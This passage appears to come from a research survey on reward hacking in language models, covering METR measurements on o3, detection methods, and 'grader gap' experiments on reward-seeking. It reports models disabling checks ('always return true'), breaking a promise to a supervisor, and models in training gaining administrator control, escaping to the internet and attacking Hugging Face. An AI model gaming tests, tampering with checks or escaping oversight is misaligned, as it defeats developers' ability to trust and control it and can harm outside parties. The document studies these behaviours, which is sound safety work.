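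Reward hacking seems to be much more common when a model can see the scoring function. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one group of tasks and about 30% on another. In the second group, the model could see the entire scoring function, which may have suggested the idea of bypassing it and made that easier to do. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR notes that the tasks also differed in other ways, such as difficulty.

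The evidence that o3 knew what it was doing is fairly strong for some tasks. METR asked it ten times whether the plan in the timing case matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On other tasks it reliably said that its hacks were acceptable. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, reprints the results:

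| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, a difference of 10 percentage points is only two runs, so the table cannot show whether any instruction helped slightly. But none came close to stopping the behaviour, so a misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to be the main cause. METR acknowledges that o3 may have treated the tasks as games in which unusual solutions were welcome.

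These counts probably miss some cases. METR compared two ways of finding hacks in the same runs from another model. Both methods caught two of the hacks, but the first missed two that the second caught, and the second missed one that the first caught. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) combined hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for edited test files. It found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The judge worked well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

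There is also some evidence from training, where a successful hack does earn reward. Rogero reprints reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one example, a model whose reward depended on passing checks planned to disable one, writing "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

Rogero also describes a longer episode in 2026, in which OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed, then fixed the flaws and continued training. The models soon found another way in, escaped to the internet and attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Rogero doesn't report that they altered a stored reward, but the episode undermines any assumption that models in training won't find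 routes their designers didn't intend.

It is unclear whether more capable models hack more often. In Rogero's survey, two studies found that they generally do, each with one model family as an exception, and a third found the opposite. Greater capability could increase hacking by helping a model find more exploits, but it could also reduce hacking by letting the model solve more tasks honestly.

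### Whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader

A model may alter a test because it represents the grader and aims to satisfy it, or because it learned a narrow trick. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI looked for the first kind of reasoning during part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training went on, the model wrote more about how its environment might score or monitor it, and it searched that environment for a grader more often. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which it said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

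Over the same period, the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed in training stayed very low. Unless many hacks went undetected, successful tampering does not explain why the model started reasoning about graders. Guessing what a grader checks can also help a model pass without tampering. This may be how thoughts about reward become common enough for training to strengthen them, which Turner's original argument treated as unlikely.

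What a model writes may not be what drives its behaviour, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the model's beliefs and measured the effect. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards some behaviour and OpenAI's leaders want the opposite. A second copy got documents with the two preferences swapped. If $f$ is the behaviour, the "grader gap" is

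$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader rewards it} \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the leaders want it}$$

The gap is positive for an agent that follows the grader and negative for one that follows its developers. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise this as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, and then finds that it cannot finish its task without the tool. The researchers compared an early and a late version of o3 from its reinforcement learning, again without safety training, and counted how often each broke the promise:

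| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the change came mainly from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep the promise. Good behaviour that depends on such a belief could disappear once the model concludes that nobody is grading it.

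The gap, averaged over 14 evaluations, also grew during training when the preferences were harmless ones about coding style. It changed comparatively little when the documents set the user against the developers, with no grader involved. The model had therefore become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more obedient to any authority.

This is the most direct evidence here against the prediction that reward will not become a main aim of trained systems, but it covers only part of what Turner claimed. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only to protect some other aim, while Turner's claim is about agents that value reward for its own sake. The tests also measure whether a model will do what a grader rewards, such as breaking a promise, not whether it will alter the grader. To do that, a model would also need access to the grader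 and some reason to expect that altering it would work.

Training a model to cheat seems to make it more sensitive to graders. In one of the coding-style tests, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack had a grader gap of 86 points, against 33 for the original. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less after similar training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work by the same researchers, warns that neither reward hacking nor sensitivity to graders implies the other. A model may have learned to mark every difficult test as "skip" without representing a grader, while a model that follows its grader may behave well as long as the grader rewards it for doing so.
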